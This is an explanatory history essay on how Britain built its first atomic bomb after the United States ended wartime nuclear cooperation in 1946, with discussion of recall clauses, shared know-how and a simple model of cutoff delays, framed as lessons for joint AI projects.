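# Nuclear Cooperation Cutoffs and the Know-How Partners Kept: Britain, France, China, Israel and the Lessons for Joint AI Projects

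## What partners share in a nuclear weapons project

A nuclear weapons project is a state's effort to make the explosive material for a bomb and to design a weapon around it. Several states began that work with a partner and lost the partner before they had a bomb. The United States shut Britain out in 1946, the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers from China in 1960, and France reduced its aid to Israel the same year. French scientists had earlier gone home from an Anglo-Canadian laboratory with knowledge that France then used. All four states still finished their projects. A cutoff is a partner's decision to stop sharing information, people, equipment or materials in a joint project. When a partner leaves or is shut out, how much the other side can take back depends on what they had shared, and so on what a bomb project consists of. States that developed advanced AI together would also face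 the question of what could be taken back.

### Two routes to a bomb

A bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Their atoms split when neutrons strike them, and each split releases more neutrons, so the reaction sustains itself. Fissile material is scarce in nature. According to IEER's *Fissile Material Basics*, uranium-235, the useful form of uranium, occurs naturally, but plutonium-239 for all practical purposes does not.

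The uranium route starts from ore. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, puts uranium-235 at 0.72 percent of natural uranium, or about seven atoms in every thousand. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and cannot sustain the explosion. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched when that share reaches 20 percent, and in weapon-grade uranium it is usually above 90 percent. Both kinds of atom are the same element, so ordinary chemistry does not separate them. Enrichment plants are big because they have to sort the atoms by a tiny difference in weight and repeat the sorting many times.

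The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel turns into plutonium. Operators then remove the fuel and separate out the plutonium chemically, which is possible because it is a different element from uranium. This step is called reprocessing. But the used fuel is so radioactive that people have to do the work by remote control behind heavy shielding, and the state needs both a reactor and a chemical plant.

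During the Second World War, the United States pursued both routes at once in the Manhattan Project. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, worked on three enrichment methods in parallel, and those at Hanford, Washington, built large reactors, chemical separation plants and workshops for making fuel. Scientists at a third site, Los Alamos, designed the weapons. Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for about 84 percent of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945, and Los Alamos for about 4 percent, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Some of that gap comes from wartime haste, since a state that trusted one enrichment method would not pay for three. Even so, Hanford alone cost more than five times as much as Los Alamos.

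A cheap component can still delay the whole project, though, because the project finishes only when its last component is ready. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes delays caused by both material and design. Material limited the uranium bomb. The uranium plants had run for a year and produced enough for a single bomb, and a second would have had to wait until January 1946. With plutonium, the problem was partly the design. The mechanism first planned for both materials would not work with plutonium, and nobody was sure that its replacement would work until the test of July 1945. The last component to be ready is usually the material. Soviet spies obtained plans of the American plutonium bomb, but by Dennis's account the Soviet Union still needed four years to build the industry required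 to produce one.

### Five kinds of shared things

Partners in a nuclear weapons project share five kinds of things. Two of them, documents and tacit knowledge, make up most of what people mean by know-how, the knowledge needed to build and run something. Tacit knowledge is learned by practice and is hard to write down.

| Kind | Can the partner get it back? | Can the partner withhold more of it? |
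|---|---|---|
| Documents | The paper, but not what readers learned from it | Yes |
| Equipment | Yes, if the ex-partner gives it up | Yes, including spare parts |
| Materials | Whatever is left, or an equal amount | Yes |
| Trained people | Only its own staff | Yes, by ending visits and training |
| Tacit knowledge | No | Only its own teaching; the ex-partner can go on practising |

Nuclear materials can be weighed and shipped back, which makes them look like the easiest thing to return, but they also get used up and mixed with other stock. The agreement under which Britain and the United States have shared nuclear weapons information since 1958 has a rule for mixed material (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Agreement Between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, compiled with amendments to July 2024). Once the supplied material can no longer be distinguished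 from the recipient's own stock, the recipient may put it to other uses as long as it keeps an equivalent amount for the agreed purpose. Withholding further deliveries is simpler, and it can badly hurt a former partner that has no plant of its own to make the material.

Equipment is easy to count and, when it is the size of a factory, hard to hide. Recovering it from a former partner still requires that partner's consent or the use of force. Even after a machine is removed, the engineers who installed it keep what they learned from it and may be able to build another.

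Documents are easy to return, but returning them achieves little because the ex-partner has already read them and may have copied them. Withholding further documents does have an effect, particularly if the ex-partner has drawings for one stage of the work but not the next.

A partner that ends cooperation can call its own experts home and withhold their future help, but it can't take back what the ex-partner's nationals learned in its laboratories before returning to their own. American export rules treat teaching as a transfer in its own right, so an exporter needs permission before it teaches. The Department of Energy lists "knowledge and expertise" alongside physical documents and electronic files, and the definition of assistance in the Code of Federal Regulations, where the US government publishes its rules, includes instruction, skills, training and working knowledge.

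Tacit knowledge is the least familiar of the five, and Dennis gives an example from outside weapons work. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms. Other laboratories read the papers but often could not build one until somebody from Berkeley came to help. Weapons designers have had similar trouble. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its staff had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying new designs and materials, so lack of practice does not fully explain the failures. Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but does not stop it.

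The boundary between these kinds also moves when tacit knowledge is built into equipment. A laboratory technique that once depended on one technician with "golden hands" can end up inside a commercially available machine. A newcomer then needs to know how to run the machine, which a supplier can refuse to sell.

### Recall and stopping further help

To recall something is to make an ex-partner unable to use what it has already received, which stopping further help does not do. A simple test is whether the ex-partner can do less the day after the cutoff than it could the day before. If advisers leave and shipments end, the ex-partner loses the future help it expected, which may be worth a great deal, but it keeps the drawings, the half-built plant and its own trained staff. If a supplier removes a reactor or a stock of uranium, it has recalled that part of its help.

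*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists a right of return among the conditions U.S. law sets for civilian nuclear agreements with states that do not have nuclear weapons. The United States may demand back the materials and equipment it transferred, along with fissile material made with them, if the partner sets off a nuclear explosive or ends its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, includes no matching right over "sensitive nuclear technology", roughly the unpublished information that matters for enrichment and reprocessing plants. It instead requires the partner to promise not to use that technology for explosives or any other military purpose, and attaches conditions to whatever the partner builds with it, but a partner that breaks the promise still has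 the technology.

The *Agreement Among the Government of Australia, the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024), to which the United States is also a party, sets the terms on which Australia will receive nuclear-powered submarines carrying conventional arms. If Australia seriously breaches its non-proliferation obligations, the other two countries may stop cooperating, and they have a separate right to require the return of material and equipment. If any of the three breaches or ends the agreement, the others may require the "return or destruction" of information as well. But the rules on the secrecy and permitted use of information continue after termination, so the drafters probably did not expect a return clause to remove it.

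The same negotiators relied more heavily on not sharing in the first place. They barred any exchange of information important to enrichment or reprocessing, and the uranium will arrive inside complete, welded power units. These limits protect know-how in a way that no return clause can. But the partners still began by sharing other information, the kind of help that is hardest to take back. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation*, an agreement that covered only information took effect in 2022, and one that allows transfers of reactors and material replaced it in January 2025.

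The agreement between Britain and the United States, whose nuclear partnership is much closer, has no return clause. Either side can end the exchange of information on one year's notice, but both keep what they have already received, under continuing rules on security and use.

Attempts to make the return of supplied items a general rule have been weak. UN Security Council Resolution 1887 of 2009, as Ford describes it in the *Fletcher Forum*, only "encouraged" suppliers to get items back from a state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 pact against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly European governments, asked instead in *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) that a departing state's materials, equipment and technology stay restricted to peaceful uses and under inspection. For technology, that is probably the most a treaty can require, and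 it still depends on the departing state agreeing to be bound.

### How to measure what a cutoff costs

If recall mostly fails, a cutoff can still cost the ex-partner time, and a simple piece of scheduling arithmetic gives the amount. Suppose a state builds the components of its project in parallel and component i takes tᵢ years. The project finishes when the slowest component is ready:

F = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

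The delay from losing a partner is the time between the project's counterfactual finish date and its actual one. The counterfactual date is when the project would probably have finished had cooperation continued.

In this example, a state on the plutonium route needs 4 years for its reactor, 5 for its reprocessing plant and 3 for its weapon design. With the partner's help, it finishes in year 5. The table shows the result of several cutoffs.

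| The cutoff adds | Reactor | Reprocessing | Design | Finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 years to design | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 years to the reactor | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 years to reprocessing | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 years to all three | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

Losing the partner's designers doesn't delay this state's project, because design had two years to spare. Losing help with reprocessing delays it by the full two years. Perhaps least intuitively, losing help with everything causes no more delay than losing help with reprocessing alone. Project managers call the spare time float. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, guidance from the US Congress's audit office, defines total float as the time an activity can slip before the finish date moves. If a cutoff adds d years to one component that had s years of float, the delay is d − s, or zero if s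 is larger.

A partner who wants to slow an ex-partner down should therefore withhold help with the bottleneck. The number of experts or tonnes of documents withdrawn is a poor guide to how much time the ex-partner loses.

The formula is a simplification and can err in either direction. Components are not fully parallel, because a reprocessing plant has nothing to process until fuel has spent time in a reactor. If the fuel in the example needs one year there, plutonium cannot be available before year 5, even though the reactor is ready in year 4. The reactor's apparent year of float is gone, so two extra years on the reactor delay the project by two years instead of one.

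Re-planning can shorten the delay that a cutoff causes. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a contest between a state racing to finish its first weapons and an opponent trying to delay it, and assumes that the state will see each obstacle and rearrange its work to lose as little time as possible. An ex-partner can do the same by moving engineers from a component with time to spare to one that is late. It may also spend more than it had planned to when it still had a partner. In principle, it could even finish sooner than it would have with the partner's help, if the cutoff turned a half-hearted programme into a national priority.

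The largest difficulty in estimating how long a cutoff delayed a project is that nobody can observe when the project would have finished without it. The schedule the partners agreed before the cutoff probably gives too early a date, because schedules with many parallel parts tend to be optimistic even when each part looks safe. In the example from GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, three activities that each have a 60 percent chance of being on time have only a 22 percent chance of all being on time. Measuring delay against the old schedule would therefore probably attribute to the cutoff some delay that would have happened even with the partner still in the project.

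## What Britain knew when American cooperation ended, 1940–1947

British scientists concluded before their American counterparts that an atomic bomb was feasible, and Britain was the first state to decide to build one. By August 1946 the United States had used two bombs in war, Britain had no plant for making fissile material, and a new American law made it a crime to give the British the information they wanted. How much the cutoff hurt Britain depends on how much it had already learned and how much the Americans would have shared without the law.

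### From leader to junior partner

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a six-page memorandum on the uranium bomb. Physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls estimated that it would need only kilograms, which made enrichment for a weapon look possible, though very expensive (Lee 2022, *Crucial?*). A government committee code-named MAUD reported in July 1941 that the idea was sound. By September Prime Minister Winston Churchill had approved a bomb project under the cover name Tube Alloys.

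The committee paid much less attention to plutonium. According to *The British Mission* (Fakley 1983), the committee's members doubted that a plutonium bomb would work and expected plutonium to require large resources to produce. They also didn't know about the work Lawrence's group at Berkeley had already done on it. Plutonium production was still the largest gap in British knowledge five years later.

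In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt proposed that Britain and the United States coordinate their atomic work or even run it jointly. Churchill took two months to answer and then made no commitment, which Lee counts among his more serious mistakes in dealing with the Americans. The British believed they were ahead. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had also warned against leaving the enrichment plant to the Americans. Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* quotes his reason, which was that whoever owned such a plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world.

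Within a year the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset", and the country lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot enrichment plant. In June 1942 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to share information without restriction. But as *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball, 2007) points out, they put nothing in writing, so the officials running the American project could ignore the agreement or pretend not to know of it.

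The US Army then took over the project and cut back the exchange. The two countries still shared information on gaseous diffusion, an enrichment method, and on heavy water, which some reactors use, but on little else. Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, said information would go to people who could use it immediately for the war effort, not to those who wanted it for after the war. Many Americans suspected that the British wanted a cheap start in a post-war nuclear industry. In February 1943 Churchill complained that the War Department was asking for news of British experiments but refusing to share any about its own.

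The United States first cut off cooperation in 1943, three years before the McMahon Act. Britain studied building a bomb alone and concluded that it could not finish in time to affect the war in Europe.

### What Churchill and Roosevelt promised

Churchill and Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. It restored the exchange of information, but how much each side had to share depended on the subject. The members of a new Combined Policy Committee (three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian) and their immediate advisers would share information about all parts of the project. Scientists doing research and development would share it fully with colleagues working on the same part. Britain got no general right to information about the design, construction and operation of large plants. The committee would approve those exchanges case by case, if they helped to finish the bomb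 sooner.

The Quebec Agreement of 1943 gave Britain almost nothing for the period after the war. Its only postwar clause let the American President set the terms for industrial and commercial benefits, and Churchill disclaimed any interest in these beyond what the President considered fair. The agreement was much firmer on third parties, barring each government from passing on information about the project without the other's consent. This also limited what Britain could tell the French scientists in the Anglo-Canadian laboratory at Montreal.

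In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met again at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short record of their conversation. Churchill got a promise he had not obtained at Quebec, that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". They also rejected a suggestion that they tell the world about the project so that it could be brought under international control.

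Hardly any American official knew about the Hyde Park record. Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed it to any member of his government. This may be a slight overstatement, because a handwritten note on the British copy mentions another copy that Admiral Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, was to hand to Cherwell. But when Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one. He received a photographed copy with a covering note from Churchill (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

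### The British Mission at Los Alamos

When the exchange resumed after Quebec, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave the British his latest progress report. The Americans already expected to spend more than a billion dollars, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist in the partnership, decided that Britain should abandon any wartime project of its own and send its people to America. About 35 joined Lawrence's enrichment team at Berkeley, and most of them stayed until the end of the war. Another team worked on gaseous diffusion but had left by the autumn of 1944.

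The British Mission at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, had 19 members among several thousand people. They joined existing groups instead of forming a British one, and most worked on assembling the bomb or on implosion, the mechanism the Americans eventually used for plutonium. Egon Bretscher, Frisch, Philip Moon, Peierls, William Penney and George Placzek each led a group, and William Marley led a section. Frisch's group was the first to show by experiment how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needed, and Bretscher worked on early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

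Penney was an expert on shock waves. According to *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo, 2023), he calculated the detonation height for the atomic bombs over Japan and worked with the American physicist Luis Alvarez to predict the blast damage. He was the only Briton on the committee that drew up the list of target cities. Lee also places him in a small "brains trust" that helped direct the whole laboratory. He therefore saw far more of the work than most scientists there, and after the war he led Britain's weapons programme.

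Groves later said the United States could have managed without the British. Lee agrees that the Americans would have built the bomb anyway, though perhaps not by August 1945. What these 19 people had learned mattered more to Britain's later programme than what they had contributed. Group leaders had learned the most, because Groves's security rules limited people to the information their jobs required, and group leaders needed to know what everyone in their group was doing.

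### An inventory for 1946

The Americans kept British scientists out of the Los Alamos groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy, and out of the factories that produced it.

| Subject | What Britain had in 1946 | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | People who had worked on the bombs, including six group leaders | A complete account, since each person knew only some parts |
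| Effects of the explosions | Penney's knowledge of blast and damage | Little that the wartime work had covered |
| Enrichment | Research experience in diffusion and at Berkeley | Engineering knowledge from the full-size American plants |
| Plutonium production | Reactor research with Canada | Knowledge of how the Americans had designed, built and run their factories |
| Plutonium as a material | Very little from Los Alamos | Its chemistry and metallurgy |
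| Manufacturing | General industrial skill | Practice in making parts to unusual accuracy |
| Uranium ore | More than it currently needed | Nothing urgent |

Britain was strong in weapon design but weak in producing fissile material, the expensive part of the Manhattan Project. If production was the bottleneck, as it usually is, the Americans had been withholding the most valuable help since 1943. Britain had never seen the factory drawings, so the law passed in 1946 did not change its access to them.

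The United States, however, needed ore that Britain held. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a history by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, describes an arrangement of July 1946 under which the two countries split new supplies equally. Stocks then piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short, which gave the British some leverage when the two sides negotiated again in 1947 and 1948.

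### "Full and effective cooperation"

The United States stopped sharing information before Congress passed any law. According to Clement Attlee, who succeeded Churchill in July 1945, the Americans announced at the end of the war that they would supply nothing more until the governments had made new arrangements. In Washington that November, Attlee, President Harry Truman and Prime Minister Mackenzie King of Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy".

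They did not define the phrase. Groves and Anderson worked out a second paper to guide the Combined Policy Committee, and minutes published by the U.S. State Department show that the American side expected it to replace the Quebec Agreement entirely. For plants, Lee notes, the Americans again offered only "mutually advantageous ad hoc arrangements".

The committee deadlocked on 15 April 1946. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of Truman's memoirs, gives both sides of the correspondence that followed. Attlee argued that the Americans had gained their engineering knowledge only because the allies had agreed to put the plants in the United States, so full cooperation had to include sharing it. Truman replied that nobody had told him the memorandum would oblige the United States to help build another country's plant, and that he would not have signed it if they had. The day before the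 signing, the three governments had asked the United Nations to take up international control of atomic energy, and Truman did not want people to say that he had started spreading plants the next morning.

American officials had other objections. Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and Arneson records that they were reluctant to help put such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also thought that the UN Charter would require them to register any new agreement, and that the publicity could upset the talks on international control.

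In a long cable on 7 June, Attlee answered that Britain had helped the American project believing it would have free access to the results. He also pointed out that the Americans were still happy to cooperate over uranium ore. He had asked Mackenzie King for support but did not get it. The Canadian embassy sent a letter saying that Canada had given the Americans full information about its own work. In Acheson (1946), *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, the American official who received the letter called it a way of avoiding any interpretation at all.

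Truman had the stronger argument about the Quebec Agreement, which had restricted plant information even during the war and promised none afterwards. The Hyde Park agreement, however, covered military work, applied after the war, and gave neither side the right to end collaboration alone. Truman's account of the correspondence does not mention it. A page initialled in private was a weak basis for binding a later president, let alone Congress, but the British had some reason to think the Americans had broken a promise. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* reports that Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, was still making this complaint in June 1947. Douglas replied that American law now bound his government.

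### The McMahon Act

That law began as a fairly liberal bill. Senator Brien McMahon introduced it on 20 December 1945, mainly to move atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the first draft left basic science unrestricted and controlled only the related technical information. Legislators struggled to separate the two. Groves also attacked the bill's security provisions as weak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

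In February 1946, while Congress was considering the McMahon bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory. The news strengthened those who wanted tight secrecy, and the bill's section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British Mission, gave the Soviet Union far more important material, but he did not influence the bill because he was not exposed until 1950.

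The Senate passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 on 1 June, the House passed it on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission cleared the data for publication. Information that fitted the definition was secret from the moment somebody produced it, even if no official had looked at it.

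The Act allowed the death penalty only if the offender intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. The lesser penalties mattered more for cooperation with Britain. Passing restricted data with intent to give "any foreign nation" an advantage could bring up to 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine. If the person only had reason to believe it would give such an advantage, the maximum was 10 years and $10,000. The Act made no exception for wartime allies. It also barred the Commission from supplying fissile material to foreign governments, and prohibited exchanges of information on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed.

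International agreements could override these rules, but the Act recognised only treaties approved by the Senate and agreements "hereafter approved by the Congress". The Quebec and Hyde Park agreements were neither. By Kimball's account, Congress as a whole did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, the year after the Act became law. Churchill told the House of Commons in April 1954 that he had shown McMahon the text on 8 January 1952, more than five years after the Act became law (Hansard, 1954). A day earlier, he had told the House that wartime secrecy made it impossible to put the agreement to Parliament, so the question of ratification had not arisen in either country (Hansard, 1954).

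Telling Congress about the Quebec Agreement earlier might not have helped Britain. The agreement required British consent before the United States used the bomb, and Brown describes how much American officials and legislators disliked that clause once they had to deal with it. A Congress anxious about spies might have written an even stricter law. Congress was also asserting control over a programme that the President and the Army had run in secret, and a private deal with a foreign leader was unlikely to persuade it to leave the President free to make more.

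The Act probably changed less than its reputation suggests. Lee discusses recent work by historians who argue that it put existing American policy into law. Truman's letter of April 1946 supports them, because in it he refused to help Britain with plants more than three months before he signed the Act. Without the Act, Britain would probably have kept more access to scientific and weapons information, and a later president could have changed the policy without asking Congress. But the British would still have had to work out for themselves how to produce plutonium. An estimate of when Britain would have built the bomb without the Act would therefore be too early if it assumed American help with the plants.

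The new Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. British scientists still at Los Alamos could no longer consult documents they had used freely during the war, including reports they had written themselves. The last member of the British Mission, Ernest Titterton, left on 12 April 1947.

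## How Britain finished its bomb, 1947–1958

On 8 January 1947, three months before Titterton left Los Alamos, a small committee of British ministers, GEN 163, secretly authorised work on atomic weapons. It met only that once, according to a chronology published by the British Academy. Attlee had left his main economic ministers out of it. The previous October, Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the President of the Board of Trade, had argued that Britain could not afford an enrichment plant costing £30–40 million. Bevin replied that Britain had to have the thing, with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Brown places the remark at the January meeting, but an official who heard it remembered it as an answer to complaints about cost, which fits the October meeting better.

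Britain had already been working towards a bomb for more than a year when it decided in January 1947 to build the weapon itself. On 18 December 1945, ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium. Christopher Hinton, an industrial engineer, managed the building of the factories from an office at Risley in Lancashire, and the physicist John Cockcroft directed a research establishment at Harwell, near Oxford.

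Margaret Gowing, whom the obituary *Margaret Mary Gowing* calls Britain's first official historian of the nuclear age, wrote that the decision had "emerged" from general assumptions about what a great power needed. She did not think it was a response to any immediate military threat. Attlee later explained that NATO did not yet exist and he feared the United States would withdraw from Europe again. The cutoff made that fear more reasonable, so it was one reason Britain had its own bomb programme, even though it also delayed that programme.

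### What the returning scientists wrote down

Penney learned only in May 1947 that he would lead the weapon work. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017), one of his first steps was to draw up a document called "Plutonium Weapon – General Description". It pooled the notes of the British scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project. None of them had seen the whole weapon, but their notes overlapped and together covered much of it. American officials could withhold the reports these scientists had written at Los Alamos but could not stop them from writing down the same knowledge again at home.

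Few of the Los Alamos veterans worked for Penney full time. According to *First Waltz*, a history of the first British bomb to enter service, most had moved to other jobs, though Fuchs, Bretscher and Titterton were at Harwell. Penney himself had unusually recent experience because he had helped with the American tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, at Groves's request. He was away from March to October 1946 and was assisting the American programme when Truman signed the McMahon Act.

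Fuchs headed theoretical physics at Harwell. In 1948 he did calculations for the British bomb and proposed an alternative to part of the design. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History names him and Penney as sources of the notes behind the British weapon. It adds that Fuchs had passed similar information to the Soviet Union, so two states that the Americans wanted to exclude were drawing on what he remembered.

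Most of Penney's staff had never seen an atomic bomb. He gathered mathematicians, chemists and other scientists. John Challens, a rocket specialist, took charge of the electrical firing system. Penney first estimated that he would need 220 people, but by mid-1948 he needed nearly 500 and had to take them from other defence projects. He seems to have had few production engineers at the centre of the work. *First Waltz* quotes an assessment that the weapon was sound in principle but "unpolished in the engineering sense", and that this led to years of expensive improvements.

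The team set out to copy the plutonium bomb the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki, but built a different one because it had to fill gaps in its knowledge and use what British factories could make, and because its engineers liked to change things. Another assessment in the same history rates the British bomb above the American weapons of late 1946 in efficiency, safety of loading and ease of storage. That comparison is flattering because the Americans kept improving their weapons in the six years before Britain tested its own.

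The British had to solve several problems afresh. They had little to go on for plutonium metal, and the Americans had also kept them out of the work on polonium, another radioactive element the bomb required. Harwell's metallurgists could make plans for plutonium metal but could not test them until 1951, when they first had enough plutonium, from Canada, to cast. Casting and machining the uranium parts took longer than anyone expected because of a shortage of tools and trouble with a furnace. According to a paper for the history of science congress iCHSTM (2013), a handful of scientists held the know-how in notebooks and in their heads, but turning it into a weapon took purpose-built laboratories and new industrial plant.

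### Plutonium without American drawings

Britain chose plutonium for its bomb, although it understood uranium-235 better. Scientists who had stayed at home during the war favoured uranium-235, while those who had been in America argued for plutonium, despite knowing little about building large reactors or handling the metal. Britain chose plutonium because it was cheaper. Officials estimated that a reactor and reprocessing plant able to supply 15 bombs a year would cost £20 million, well below the price of an enrichment plant. The choice also saved time, because the enrichment plant that Britain built at Capenhurst did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1954.

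Lord Portal, the wartime head of the Royal Air Force, ran the programme and soon had doubts about the reactor. In May 1946 Groves advised him not to build one. In the Hanford reactors, neutrons were gradually damaging the graphite used to slow them down. They knocked its atoms out of place, which changed its shape and stored energy in it. This damage, called the Wigner effect, had almost shut Hanford down. Groves's warning was accurate, but it gave the British reason to hesitate without the technical details they needed to solve the problem.

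The British also had to decide how to cool the reactor. Hanford used water, but according to *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025), the British worried that a loss of cooling water would require them to evacuate a large area, and they did not have enough empty land. By April 1947 Hinton had persuaded Portal to use a gas. Hinton's engineers preferred helium, which does not burn or feed a fire, but the main supplier was the United States, and the McMahon Act ruled out American supplies for making weapons, so they settled on air. The cutoff had changed the design of Britain's reactors by denying it a material rather than secret information.

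Construction began in September 1947 on the Cumberland coast, at a site the government named Windscale. Four months later, the Americans partly reopened the exchange because they wanted uranium ore and the British had a growing stockpile. Under the January 1948 arrangement, usually called the modus vivendi, the two governments dropped the Quebec Agreement, the United States received all the Congo's ore for the next two years, and Britain could again receive some technical information. Brown notes that the stated justification was that this would help "common defense and security".

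Britain got at least one thing of great value in 1948. Walter Zinn, an American reactor physicist, visited and explained what the United States had learned about the Wigner effect. The British redid their calculations and had to change the layout of the graphite blocks, which workers were already machining. If they had found the mistake after the reactors were running, they might have lost a great deal more time. But the Americans grew uneasy about helping with plutonium once Donald Maclean of the British embassy told the Combined Policy Committee that Britain was going to make weapons. (Maclean was himself a Soviet spy, though neither government knew it.)

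The British relied on Canada for reprocessing. A team at the wartime Montreal Laboratory had devised a new separation process and tried it on a spent fuel rod from Hanford, which yielded 20 milligrams of plutonium. A pilot plant at Chalk River in Ontario then ran until 1950. The process also recovered the leftover uranium, which the wartime American method had largely wasted. Hinton's engineers built a full-size version at Windscale, finished it on schedule in April 1951 and ran it for twelve years. Canada also supplied some plutonium. Britain's continuing partnership with Canada happened to cover part of what the Americans had withheld.

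The Windscale reactors gave more trouble. The first started up in October 1950 and the second in June 1951, but their output was too low because the designers had made errors in their calculations. Lorna Arnold, who worked on the official history with Gowing and later wrote the standard account of the Windscale fire, described one repair in a passage quoted by Lowry (2017). Some metal had to be removed from the fuel cartridges because it was absorbing neutrons. There was no time to send the cartridges back to the factory, so Tom Tuohy, the deputy works manager, and his staff removed the metal on site. The designers might well have avoided the error if they had had Hanford's operating figures.

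### What was ready last

Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952, off the Monte Bello Islands in Australia. The dates when the main components became available show what determined the timing of the test.

| Component | When it was ready |
|---|---|
| First reactor | October 1950 |
| Reprocessing plant | April 1951; first radioactive fuel in February 1952 |
| Bomb assemblies without plutonium | Loaded for Australia on 5 June 1952 |
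| Polonium | Plant working from June 1952 |
| Plutonium | First shipment to Penney in June 1952; enough for a bomb due by 1 August |

Plutonium was the bottleneck. The ship carrying the rest of the bomb left Britain while Windscale was still making the plutonium, which followed by air. The reprocessing plant was finished ten months before it received any radioactive fuel, so the reactors caused most of the delay. The first plutonium that Windscale cast, in March 1952, was too impure for a bomb, and staff at Windscale and Harwell had to improve the process and take extraordinary measures to meet the August deadline.

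Weapon design was not far behind, though. The explosives arrived only in 1952, and the polonium only just in time. Some of this closeness was probably deliberate, since a team that knows there will be no plutonium before the summer of 1952 has little reason to finish in 1950. The weapons laboratory at Aldermaston took over its plutonium building in April 1952, the month it expected the first delivery. Penney's team also shortened the wait for plutonium by improving the design so that it needed 15 percent less than planned. A schedule that treats each component separately would not show this effect.

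After the test, the bottleneck shifted to aircraft and non-nuclear parts. The Royal Air Force received its first bombs, code-named Blue Danube, in November 1953, but it had no aircraft to carry them. *First Waltz* dates the delivery of the first operational bomber to June 1955 and the first live drop to October 1956. The firm making the electrical firing units had delivered none of its first 25 by the end of 1954. A government evaluation found that these units and a clockwork fuse, rather than the radioactive parts, were limiting supply. A state that has tested a bomb may still be years away from being able to use one, and more plutonium would not have shortened Britain's wait.

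### How long the cutoff delayed Britain

Gowing and Arnold judged the programme remarkably economical and efficient, though still expensive. The paper for iCHSTM likewise calls the time from January 1947 to October 1952 remarkably short. But that count starts late, because the bomb's date depended on plutonium, and ministers approved the reactor in December 1945. The work that mattered most therefore took nearly seven years. Britain met its own target of late 1952, but that does not show the programme was fast, because officials set the target after the cutoff, when they already knew they would be working without American plans.

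A better approach is to estimate how much time American plant information could have saved at each stage of the plutonium work. The savings in this table are rough judgements.

| Stage | Time taken | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to start of construction (December 1945 to September 1947) | 21 months | 3–9 months |
| Construction to first reactor running (to October 1950) | 37 months | 0–6 months |
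| First reactor running to enough plutonium for a bomb (to August 1952) | 22 months | 3–6 months |
| Total | 80 months | 6–21 months |

In the first stage, Britain spent a long time doubting the reactor and then choosing how to cool it. American information would have settled some of the doubts, but Britain would still have been short of land. American drawings would have helped less during construction, when money, materials and skilled workers were scarce after six years of war. In the last stage, American information would have saved time by helping Britain avoid the miscalculated output and the impure metal.

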